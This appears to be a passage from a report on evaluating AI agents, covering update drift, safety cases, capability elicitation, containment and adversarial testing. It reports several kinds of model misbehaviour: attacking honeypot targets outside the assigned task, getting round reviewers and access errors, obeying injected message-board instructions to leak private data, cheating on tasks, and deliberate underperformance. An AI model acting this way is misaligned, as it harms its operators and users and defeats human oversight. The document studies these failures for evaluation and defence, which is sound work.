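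With all four figures, the company can divide the increase of 0.5 points between the suppliers and the update. Moving the March version to September's negotiations adds 0.8 points, and replacing it with the September version then subtracts 0.3. If the company makes the changes in the other order, the update subtracts 0.1 points and the change in suppliers adds 0.6. The results differ because the update helps more against pushy suppliers, so a company should report the results for both orders or choose one order beforehand.

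The company can easily get two of the four figures by auditing what each version did in its own month. The other two require replays, which are limited because, as described earlier, the real suppliers never reacted to the version being tested. To run these replays, the company should keep the old version running in a sandbox and save whole records, including the tools' responses, rather than only a monthly rate.

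### Measuring drift between versions

A company that rents its model may receive an update it didn't ask for. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, warn that such an update can silently change behaviour that the operator has already validated, and propose that operators report "update drift" along with their other results. A simple measure of it is

D = Σ wᵢ |pᵢ(new) − pᵢ(old)|

where wᵢ is the share of the agent's work that is of type i, and pᵢ is each version's rate of misbehaviour on that type. The vertical bars mean that rises and falls both count as positive, so they cannot cancel.

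For example, the purchasing company might run each version in 5,000 simulated negotiations with familiar suppliers and 5,000 with new ones. The company places half of its real orders with each group.

| Suppliers | Old version overspends | New version overspends | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 20 times (0.4%) | 5 times (0.1%) | −0.3 points |
| New | 20 times (0.4%) | 35 times (0.7%) | +0.3 points |
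| All | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0 |

The overall rate has not changed, but D is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.3 points, because the agent has become less careful with new suppliers and more careful with the other group. This would start to cost the company money if it placed 80 per cent of its orders with new suppliers. The overall rate would then be 0.58 per cent with the new version, compared with 0.4 per cent with the old one.

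D is almost never zero, because two batches of runs differ by chance. With these sample sizes and a rate of 0.4 per cent, two identical versions would give a D of about 0.1 points on average. The company can check this by running the old version twice and comparing the two batches. A D of 0.3 points is well above 0.1, so the change is probably real.

Such an average can still hide a small rise in a very harmful behaviour. Abbas and colleagues set a maximum tolerated probability for each severe failure, and gains elsewhere cannot make up for exceeding it. The company could adopt both rules, investigating any update with a D above 0.2 and rejecting any that exceeds one of these limits, whatever its D.

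The same formula works for a change in the environment if the company keeps the version fixed and compares two months instead. It cannot include a type of counterparty or task that is missing from the test set, because the pᵢ for that type is unknown for both versions. The result does not show that anything was left out.

### Recalibration and the duty to re-evaluate

To recalibrate a test, a company compares the rate it predicted with the rate it later finds in real use and adjusts the next prediction. When Williams and colleagues simulated GPT-5.2, they got 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but the real rate in ChatGPT was 56.0. Raising the GPT-5.4 forecast of 36.5 in the same proportion gives 54.4, much closer to the real rate of 63.4.

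The same correction works less well across all nine kinds of disallowed content, where it brings four forecasts closer to the real rates, moves four further away and leaves one about the same. An error measured on one model therefore only sometimes carries over to the next, so a company that corrected its test once and relied on that correction could make its forecasts worse.

The case for frequent recalibration is stronger. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that variation. They suspect that replaying only the most recent conversations would have given better forecasts. Older data still have some value. Forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared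 with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent traffic. The data's age may explain only part of that gap, because WildChat's users also differ from OpenAI's current users.

The number of real dealings someone can check limits recalibration. If auditors examine 1,000 orders and find four over the limit, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.0 per cent, so they could easily miss a doubling of the rate. A company can re-test as soon as it changes its own agent's model or tools, but it gets no notice when its suppliers change theirs, which is a reason to audit on a fixed schedule as well.

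Developers of the most advanced models can also commit to re-evaluation by signing the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which dates from July 2025. Signatories agree to update their risk report on a model when they have reason to believe that their case for its safety no longer holds. Grounds for an update include new tools, a material change in how people use the model, and a serious incident. Signatories also agree to send the EU's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, but they can skip this for any model whose capabilities, propensities and affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do) have not changed.

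The scope of that exemption depends on what "propensities" means. If a propensity belongs to the model alone, an unchanged model has unchanged propensities, and no six-monthly update is due even if the model now works among very different agents. If a propensity is a rate under stated conditions, the same model's propensities may have changed a great deal. The broader duty could still require an update, because the Code also treats developments that undermine the validity of earlier evaluations as grounds for one, but the developer has to learn of those developments first. The evidence will often be in logs held by the companies that run the agents, and the Code places no duties on those companies.

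## What capability tests can show in open environments

A company whose agent works in an open environment may have no relevant records to replay and no way to bring the other parties into a sandbox, but it can still test what the agent is able to do. Suppose the purchasing agent's account rejects every order above $10,000 and the agent has no other way to commit the company's money. Then the agent can't place a $15,000 order, whatever a supplier's agent says to it, and the company doesn't need to know which suppliers it will meet. The agent's chance of success is zero under all conditions, so it doesn't matter how often it tries. If the chance is small but above zero, it still sets an upper limit on the rate of such orders, as it did for the booking agent.

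### The argument from inability

Developers of advanced models use the same reasoning on a larger scale when they write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In one kind of safety case, called an inability argument, they argue that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. According to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024), developers had until then relied mainly on inability arguments. The paper treats capability tests as evidence about the chance of an unacceptable outcome if the AI schemes, meaning that it secretly pursues goals its developers don't share. Developers who argue this way assume the worst about a model's propensity, so they don't have to measure it.

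*Safety Cases* (2024) sets out what a developer has to establish. If the worry is that a model could break into hospital networks, the steps are:

1. A red team, made up of specialists who play the attacker, works out how people or AI systems could do this with an unrestricted version of the model.
2. The red team designs proxy tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans could complete.
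3. The model fails the proxy tasks, even after the developer has trained it to do them.
4. That training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has.
5. The model will keep failing for as long as it is in use, even if it learns or someone modifies it.
6. The red team is about as good at finding harmful plans as the model's users and the model itself.

The developer can observe the third step directly, but the rest depend largely on judgement. The fifth and sixth are especially hard to defend in an open environment, where an agent can acquire new tools and the red team has to be as inventive as anyone the agent might encounter.

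*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case that divides the claim into capability "red lines" and gives evidence that the system has not crossed any of them. The sketch is only an illustration, and the paper doesn't claim that such a case would be sufficient. Developers' safety frameworks contain similar thresholds, and a model that reaches one needs stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) makes an inability argument of this kind for biology. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is Critical in biology if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. One of the four proxy tasks is to predict how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The warning level is an R² of 0.60, meaning that the predictions account for 60 per cent of the variation in the laboratory results. OpenAI chose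 this level after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40 and also stayed below the warning level on the other three tasks, so OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical in biology.

### A model that crossed the threshold

In cybersecurity, OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion. A model is Critical there if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A model is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

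On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It tightened its controls and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. An inability argument requires the developer to show that the model lacks the capability, because a developer that waited for proof of danger would be treating missing evidence as evidence of safety.

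OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, designates Astra as the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity. In tests led by experts, Astra built an attack that began when a web browser opened a file, then escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer. It also combined several flaws in a well-protected operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

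After that, OpenAI could no longer claim that Astra was unable to do serious harm. Its case for releasing the model rests instead on training Astra to refuse harmful requests and respect restrictions, monitoring what it does, and limiting who can use its most advanced cyber capabilities.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

Reid and colleagues point out that one example is enough to show that a capability exists, while ruling one out would take exhaustive testing. They are writing about counterparties with a reason to hide what they can do, but the same asymmetry applies to a company's own agent. If an agent succeeds at a harmful task in 5 per cent of attempts, a tester who tries ten times has a 60 per cent chance of seeing only failures, while an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

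Strictly, one success shows only that the agent can sometimes do the task, whereas having the capability means usually succeeding. This distinction matters less when a single success would do serious damage.

A success can also show a different ability from the one the tester meant to measure. ExploitBench, a benchmark on which Astra scored 100 per cent, asks models to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, so it recalled another published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the score. It built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

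A model may fail a capability test because of poor elicitation. On a multiple-choice test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra answered 63 per cent of 60 questions correctly, below the experts' 80 per cent. But it had refused to answer many, and when OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90 per cent. Whether Astra scored above the experts therefore depended on how OpenAI treated its tendency to refuse.

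*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's plan for avoiding such errors. The developer tests at the highest settings with the best scaffolds available, uses a version of the model that almost never refuses, and may train the model further if it intends to release the weights. It still regards any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". A model may also deliberately perform worse than it can.

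*Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how testers elicited that capability. The paper cites the evaluation group Apollo Research, which observed that models that fail without tools or a scaffold often succeed with better elicitation. An argument that a model can't do something can therefore become outdated when somebody publishes a better scaffold, even if the model and its counterparties stay the same.

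### How much the set-up changes a score

The same model can get very different scores with different scaffolds. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of puzzles with a standard scaffold that testers use for every model, and 95 per cent with one that its developer designed for it. The first score is more useful for comparing the model with others, and the second for finding out which puzzles it can't solve.

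Capability scores also depend on the scoring rules. According to OpenAI, ExploitBench gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of its five attempts ends with the model running code of its choice. A model that succeeded in 30 per cent of independent attempts would get full credit about 83 per cent of the time. Testers also have to decide how to score cheating. If an agent solves 40 of 100 tasks properly and gets the required result on another 30 by cheating, its score is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. The higher figure may be the right one for a company worried about what the agent could achieve by any means, but not for one that wants the work done properly.

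Conditions can also change while an agent is working. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects coding agents. An agent works on a real software task up to a checkpoint, where the researchers save its history, its files and the state of its tools. They then restart it twice from there, once with everything unchanged and once with a change that affects the task, such as a colleague's edit to the code or a revised goal from the user. The task remains solvable in every case. There are 120 scenarios with nine checkpoints each, which gives 1,080 pairs of runs per system.

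| System | Success, nothing changed | Success after a change | Share of unchanged successes that also succeeded after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 24.8% | 30.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.0% | 18.3% | 26.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.2% | 12.6% | 23.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 31.4% | 12.1% | 25.1% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 29.4% | 10.3% | 29.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.6% |

All 17 systems did worse after a change. The eight best ranked in the same order in both conditions, but the changes cut their success rates by factors of 2.6 to 3.7. The ordinary score is therefore a good guide to which agent is better, but it overstates how often an agent will succeed after a change.

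The last column probably understates how much the agents retain, because an agent restarted from the same point can fail by chance where it succeeded before. Astra succeeded only after the change in about 4 per cent of its pairs. Restarting each agent twice with nothing changed would show how much of the loss is due to chance.

None of the 17 systems succeeded in both runs of a pair when the change affected a tool or a login session, or when the agent's evidence had become outdated. Strict scoring may partly explain this, because a run counts as a success only if it passes every check. Some of those checks catch failures that ordinary tests miss. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol fixed the original problem and passed all 39 original tests, but deleted a colleague's new addition to the code.

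An inability argument depends on the highest performance an agent can reach under any conditions, but the lowest may matter more to a company that depends on its agent. A less capable agent is not always safer, because it may lack a capability it needs in order to obey. The invented procurement agent that missed its buyer's lower limit, for example, needed to be able to notice the change.

Some capabilities exist only relative to an opponent. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Zhu and colleagues in which more capable agents got significantly better results when negotiating with other agents. A purchasing agent that can negotiate a fair price this year may be unable to next year because its suppliers have bought stronger models. A test of its negotiating skill would then go out of date, as a measured propensity would.

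### Abilities that other agents supply

The purchasing agent's $10,000 limit holds only if the agent has no other way to commit the company's money. A supplier's agent might offer 60 days' credit on a $15,000 order and accept confirmation by email. If the purchasing agent agrees, the order never goes through the payment account, and the company owes $15,000. The earlier test correctly showed that the account would reject the order, but it didn't include a supplier that could offer another way to buy.

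Agents can also combine skills. Suppose one agent finds a security flaw in 60 per cent of attempts but can never exploit one, while another can exploit half the flaws it receives but never finds any. Each would score zero on a test of complete attacks. Together they would succeed 30 per cent of the time if the first could describe the flaw clearly to the second.

Reid and colleagues cite a warning by Tomašev and colleagues that a group of specialised agents could develop a dangerous joint capability even if no member had crossed a threshold by itself. The warning is theoretical, and the related experiments that Reid and colleagues describe are about coordination. Ashery and colleagues found that populations of language models settled on shared conventions without central direction. Riedl found that agents told to consider what others might do took on stable, distinct roles that nobody had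 assigned. Neither result shows that a group can do serious harm that its members could not do alone.

The UK AI Security Institute's live trial comes closer, because later agents used accounts that an earlier agent had left for them. But the later agents might have been able to create their own accounts.

A tester could allow for outside help by giving the agent the best public tools and a stronger model to consult. But this may greatly weaken the inability argument. An agent built on a weak model could ask an agent built on Astra to do a task it can't do itself, and its success would then depend partly on whether that agent complied. A weak model does not reliably limit what an agent can do if the agent can freely send messages and hire services.

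### What a capability leaves unsettled

A test that reveals a capability does not show how often the model will use it unprompted. OpenAI tested this separately with a "honeypot", a tempting target that the model should leave alone. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, another hacking benchmark, in which a model proves that it has broken into a system by retrieving a hidden code. It then planted a second code outside the assigned target, in the software surrounding the test.

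GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4 per cent of runs (56 per cent according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*). Astra never attacked them, and solved the assigned problem in 1.3 per cent of runs. In this test, the model less capable at hacking was much more likely to attack something it should have left alone. Astra behaved worse than Sol in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations, so a company could not have used either model's capability score to predict which one would behave better in its own deployment.

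A model that never tries to get round one kind of restriction may still try to get round another. OpenAI also tested what the models do after an automated reviewer blocks a command. Sol tried to get round the reviewer in 5 per cent of runs, and Astra never did. But when the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the software they were using, Sol looked for a way round it in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. OpenAI acknowledges that the honeypot test had only two planted targets and unusually difficult tasks, so its result doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit on its authority.

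### The disagreement about priorities

Reid and colleagues expect evaluators to rely more on capability tests as they become less certain about the conditions an agent will meet. Sehwag and colleagues, who built PropensityBench, call for the opposite shift, from "static capability audits" to tests of propensity. They argue that a model may conceal a capability, or gain one quickly through new tools or further training, so finding that it lacks the capability gives little lasting assurance of safety. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also expect propensities to matter more as agents improve.

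The two sides are partly answering different questions. Reid and colleagues are concerned with what an evaluator can learn when the counterparties are unknown. The other researchers are concerned with what will keep people safe once models are able to do harm. A company could face either problem without the other:

| | Counterparties known | Counterparties unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent lacks the ability** | An inability argument may be enough. | An inability argument may be enough if no counterparty can supply the missing ability. |
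| **Agent has the ability** | The company can measure propensity in a realistic simulation. | A capability test gives a known answer, and no propensity test covers every counterparty. |

They conflict in the bottom-right cell, which describes an agent built on a model like Astra working on the open web. Astra can attack a well-protected computer system, so repeating the test of that capability will not help. On this point, Sehwag and colleagues are right that the remaining uncertainty is about propensity.

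PropensityBench cannot resolve that uncertainty. It shows that some scripted pressures can lead a model to misuse a harmful tool, but it doesn't measure how often strangers create such conditions or whether they will create worse ones. If the model doesn't misuse the tool, the result has the same weakness as a failed capability test, because a more inventive tester might have provoked the misuse.

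Sehwag and colleagues argue that capabilities can change quickly, but so can propensities. Developers alter what a model tends to do whenever they retrain it, sometimes without meaning to. If rapid change is a reason to distrust an old capability test, the same applies to an old propensity test.

Capability limits are also disappearing at different speeds in different fields. OpenAI rates Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The same model can therefore need careful propensity testing for one kind of harm, while its limited capability is still some evidence of safety for another.

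Reid and colleagues' claim remains useful in the bottom-right cell if "capability" refers to the whole deployed system, including its accounts, tools and permissions. A company cannot remove Astra's knowledge of how to exploit a flaw, but it can decide whether the agent has access to anything worth attacking. The purpose of the capability test then becomes to find the worst this agent could do with the access it has.

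### Narrower permissions

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) separates arguments that a system is incapable of serious harm from "control arguments", which are arguments that a system is capable of such harm but restrictions prevent it from using that capability. The paper's example of a control argument also depends on the assumption that nobody will steal the model's weights or modify the system to remove the restrictions. A company that rents its model would add the assumption that nobody will later give the agent wider access without a new review.

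The paper also lists training a model to refuse harmful requests as one reason it may be incapable of harm. But a model that refuses may still know how to comply, so this training changes its propensity. The difference matters in an open environment, where a persuasive counterparty may overcome a refusal but cannot change what a payment account allows.

A written instruction also works by changing propensity. OpenAI tested models on office tasks designed to invite mistakes, such as purchases with ambiguous instructions. It then repeated the tests after giving the models a policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The policy reduced the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0 to 7.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8 to 4.3 per cent for Astra. If the payment system had refused every transaction the user had not approved, the rate for both models would have been zero, unless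 they could obtain or forge that approval.

Permissions have to limit totals as well as single acts. If the purchasing agent can spend $10,000 an order and place 40 orders a day, it can spend $400,000 in a day before anyone checks. Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast an agent can act, how often it can call a tool and how much it can use in total. If the company caps spending at $25,000 a day and stops the agent from buying on credit, it knows the most it can lose through that account in a day, whoever the suppliers are.

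Reid and colleagues suggest checking such limits with containment testing, in which red teamers take the place of the agent's model and try to break out of the agent's restrictions. The testers don't have to predict how often a model would attempt this, and they can try ideas that a model would seldom think of. If they fail, a better team might still succeed, but a short list of permitted actions is much easier to search than everything a model might do on an open network.

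The main drawback of tight permissions is that they make the agent less useful. If 3 per cent of the company's legitimate orders exceed $10,000, an employee has to handle them. Tight permissions also don't suit a general assistant whose owner wants it to deal with unfamiliar websites and services. That work requires broad access, so the agent's behaviour still matters.

### Tests against hostile counterparties

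A company that cannot narrow the agent's access any further can test the agent against counterparties that are trying to exploit it. Reid and colleagues recommend this when nobody can verify a counterparty's intentions or abilities. The red team plays the supplier and tries every tactic it can think of. It is looking for the worst outcome it can cause, so it doesn't need to know how common hostile suppliers are.

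Agents can be easy to deceive. Reid and colleagues cite WOLF, a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which some players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In another study they cite, adding one persuasive adversary to a debate among agents lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Tests with only cooperative partners would not have revealed this weakness.

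In a test closer to an agent's ordinary work, OpenAI gave a model a web-browsing task on a simulated system with a message board, where other agents had apparently left instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. The testers repeatedly revised the set-up to make it tempting.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Engaged with the message board | 84% | 27% |
| Followed the improper instructions | 52% | 0% |

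These rates show that Sol was vulnerable to this kind of approach. They do not predict how often either model would obey a stranger in real use, because most strangers are not trying to corrupt it. Astra's rate of zero is encouraging, but the messages were already on the board when the test began, so the test does not show how Astra would respond to a live attacker who read its first refusal and tried something else.

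The risk also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. The security company Gray Swan tested the two models on 1,810 hidden instructions of the kind an agent might find on a web page. OpenAI reports that the estimated chance of at least one successful attack within 15 attempts was 27.0 per cent for Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, Astra's figure would imply a chance of about 0.6 per cent per attempt and about 45 per cent over 100 attempts. The real increase would probably be smaller, because some tasks are harder to attack than others. A company still needs to know how many attempts a stranger can make, and it can limit that number by having the agent end a negotiation after repeated suspicious requests.

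Hostile tests therefore measure how an agent behaves under the worst pressure the testers could devise. This measurement falls between a capability result and a deployment rate. As with elicitation, the true worst case may be worse than the tests show.

### Measuring the parts of cooperation

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* proposes another way to deal with unknown counterparties. Evaluators would measure the separate capabilities and propensities that make an agent cooperate, then use them to predict how its interactions with others will turn out. The foundation doubts that more experiments with classic games, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, would help. Models' training data probably includes these games, small changes in wording can alter their choices, and an agent may appear cooperative only because it lacks the strategic skill to exploit anyone.

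The proposal lists 27 properties in five groups:

| Group | Example | What an evaluator might ask about the purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic motives | Impartiality | Does it treat some suppliers better for irrelevant reasons? |
| Models of itself and others | Baseline assumptions | What does it assume about a supplier it knows nothing about? |
| Communication and commitments | Trustworthiness | Does it keep a promise that has become expensive? |
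| Social norms | Normative compliance | Does it follow a marketplace's customs once it has identified them? |
| Strategy | Exploitability | How easily can a supplier take advantage of it? |

Many of these can be either a capability or a propensity. For example, an agent may be able to deceive a supplier without being inclined to, so an evaluator would want to measure both.

The proposal requires research that uses many different tasks to establish how much of a property an agent has, and research into how that property affects what happens when agents interact. As an example of the latter, the foundation cites a study by Piatti and colleagues in which agents managed a shared resource more sustainably when they considered what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

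If both kinds succeeded, a company could measure its agent once and predict how it would behave with many kinds of supplier. The trait scales were meant to allow similar predictions, and this approach faces some of the same difficulties. In Perrault and Wilder's experiment, one word in the description of another model changed how much GPT-5.6 Sol would sacrifice for that model, so a measurement of altruism could depend on the wording of the test.

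The Cooperative AI Foundation recognises that a property may appear in one group of agents and not in another, and that omitting or misdefining an important property could make earlier results obsolete. It also warns that the motives of current models, which developers train to be helpful and harmless, may reveal little about later agents trained for other purposes. A later version of the proposal, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds "interactive properties", which appear only in relation to other agents. Evaluators would again have to choose those other agents to measure these properties.

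Neither version reports an experiment testing whether the listed properties predict how agents behave together, but the foundation suggests using simulations to test this. Evaluators would measure a set of agents, predict how a negotiation between them will end, and then run it. For the purchasing agent, they might measure its exploitability and baseline assumptions, predict how often it will overspend with five new suppliers' agents, and compare the prediction with the result. If the predictions held for suppliers not involved in developing the measures, a company would have some reason to trust such predictions when its agent deals with unfamiliar suppliers.
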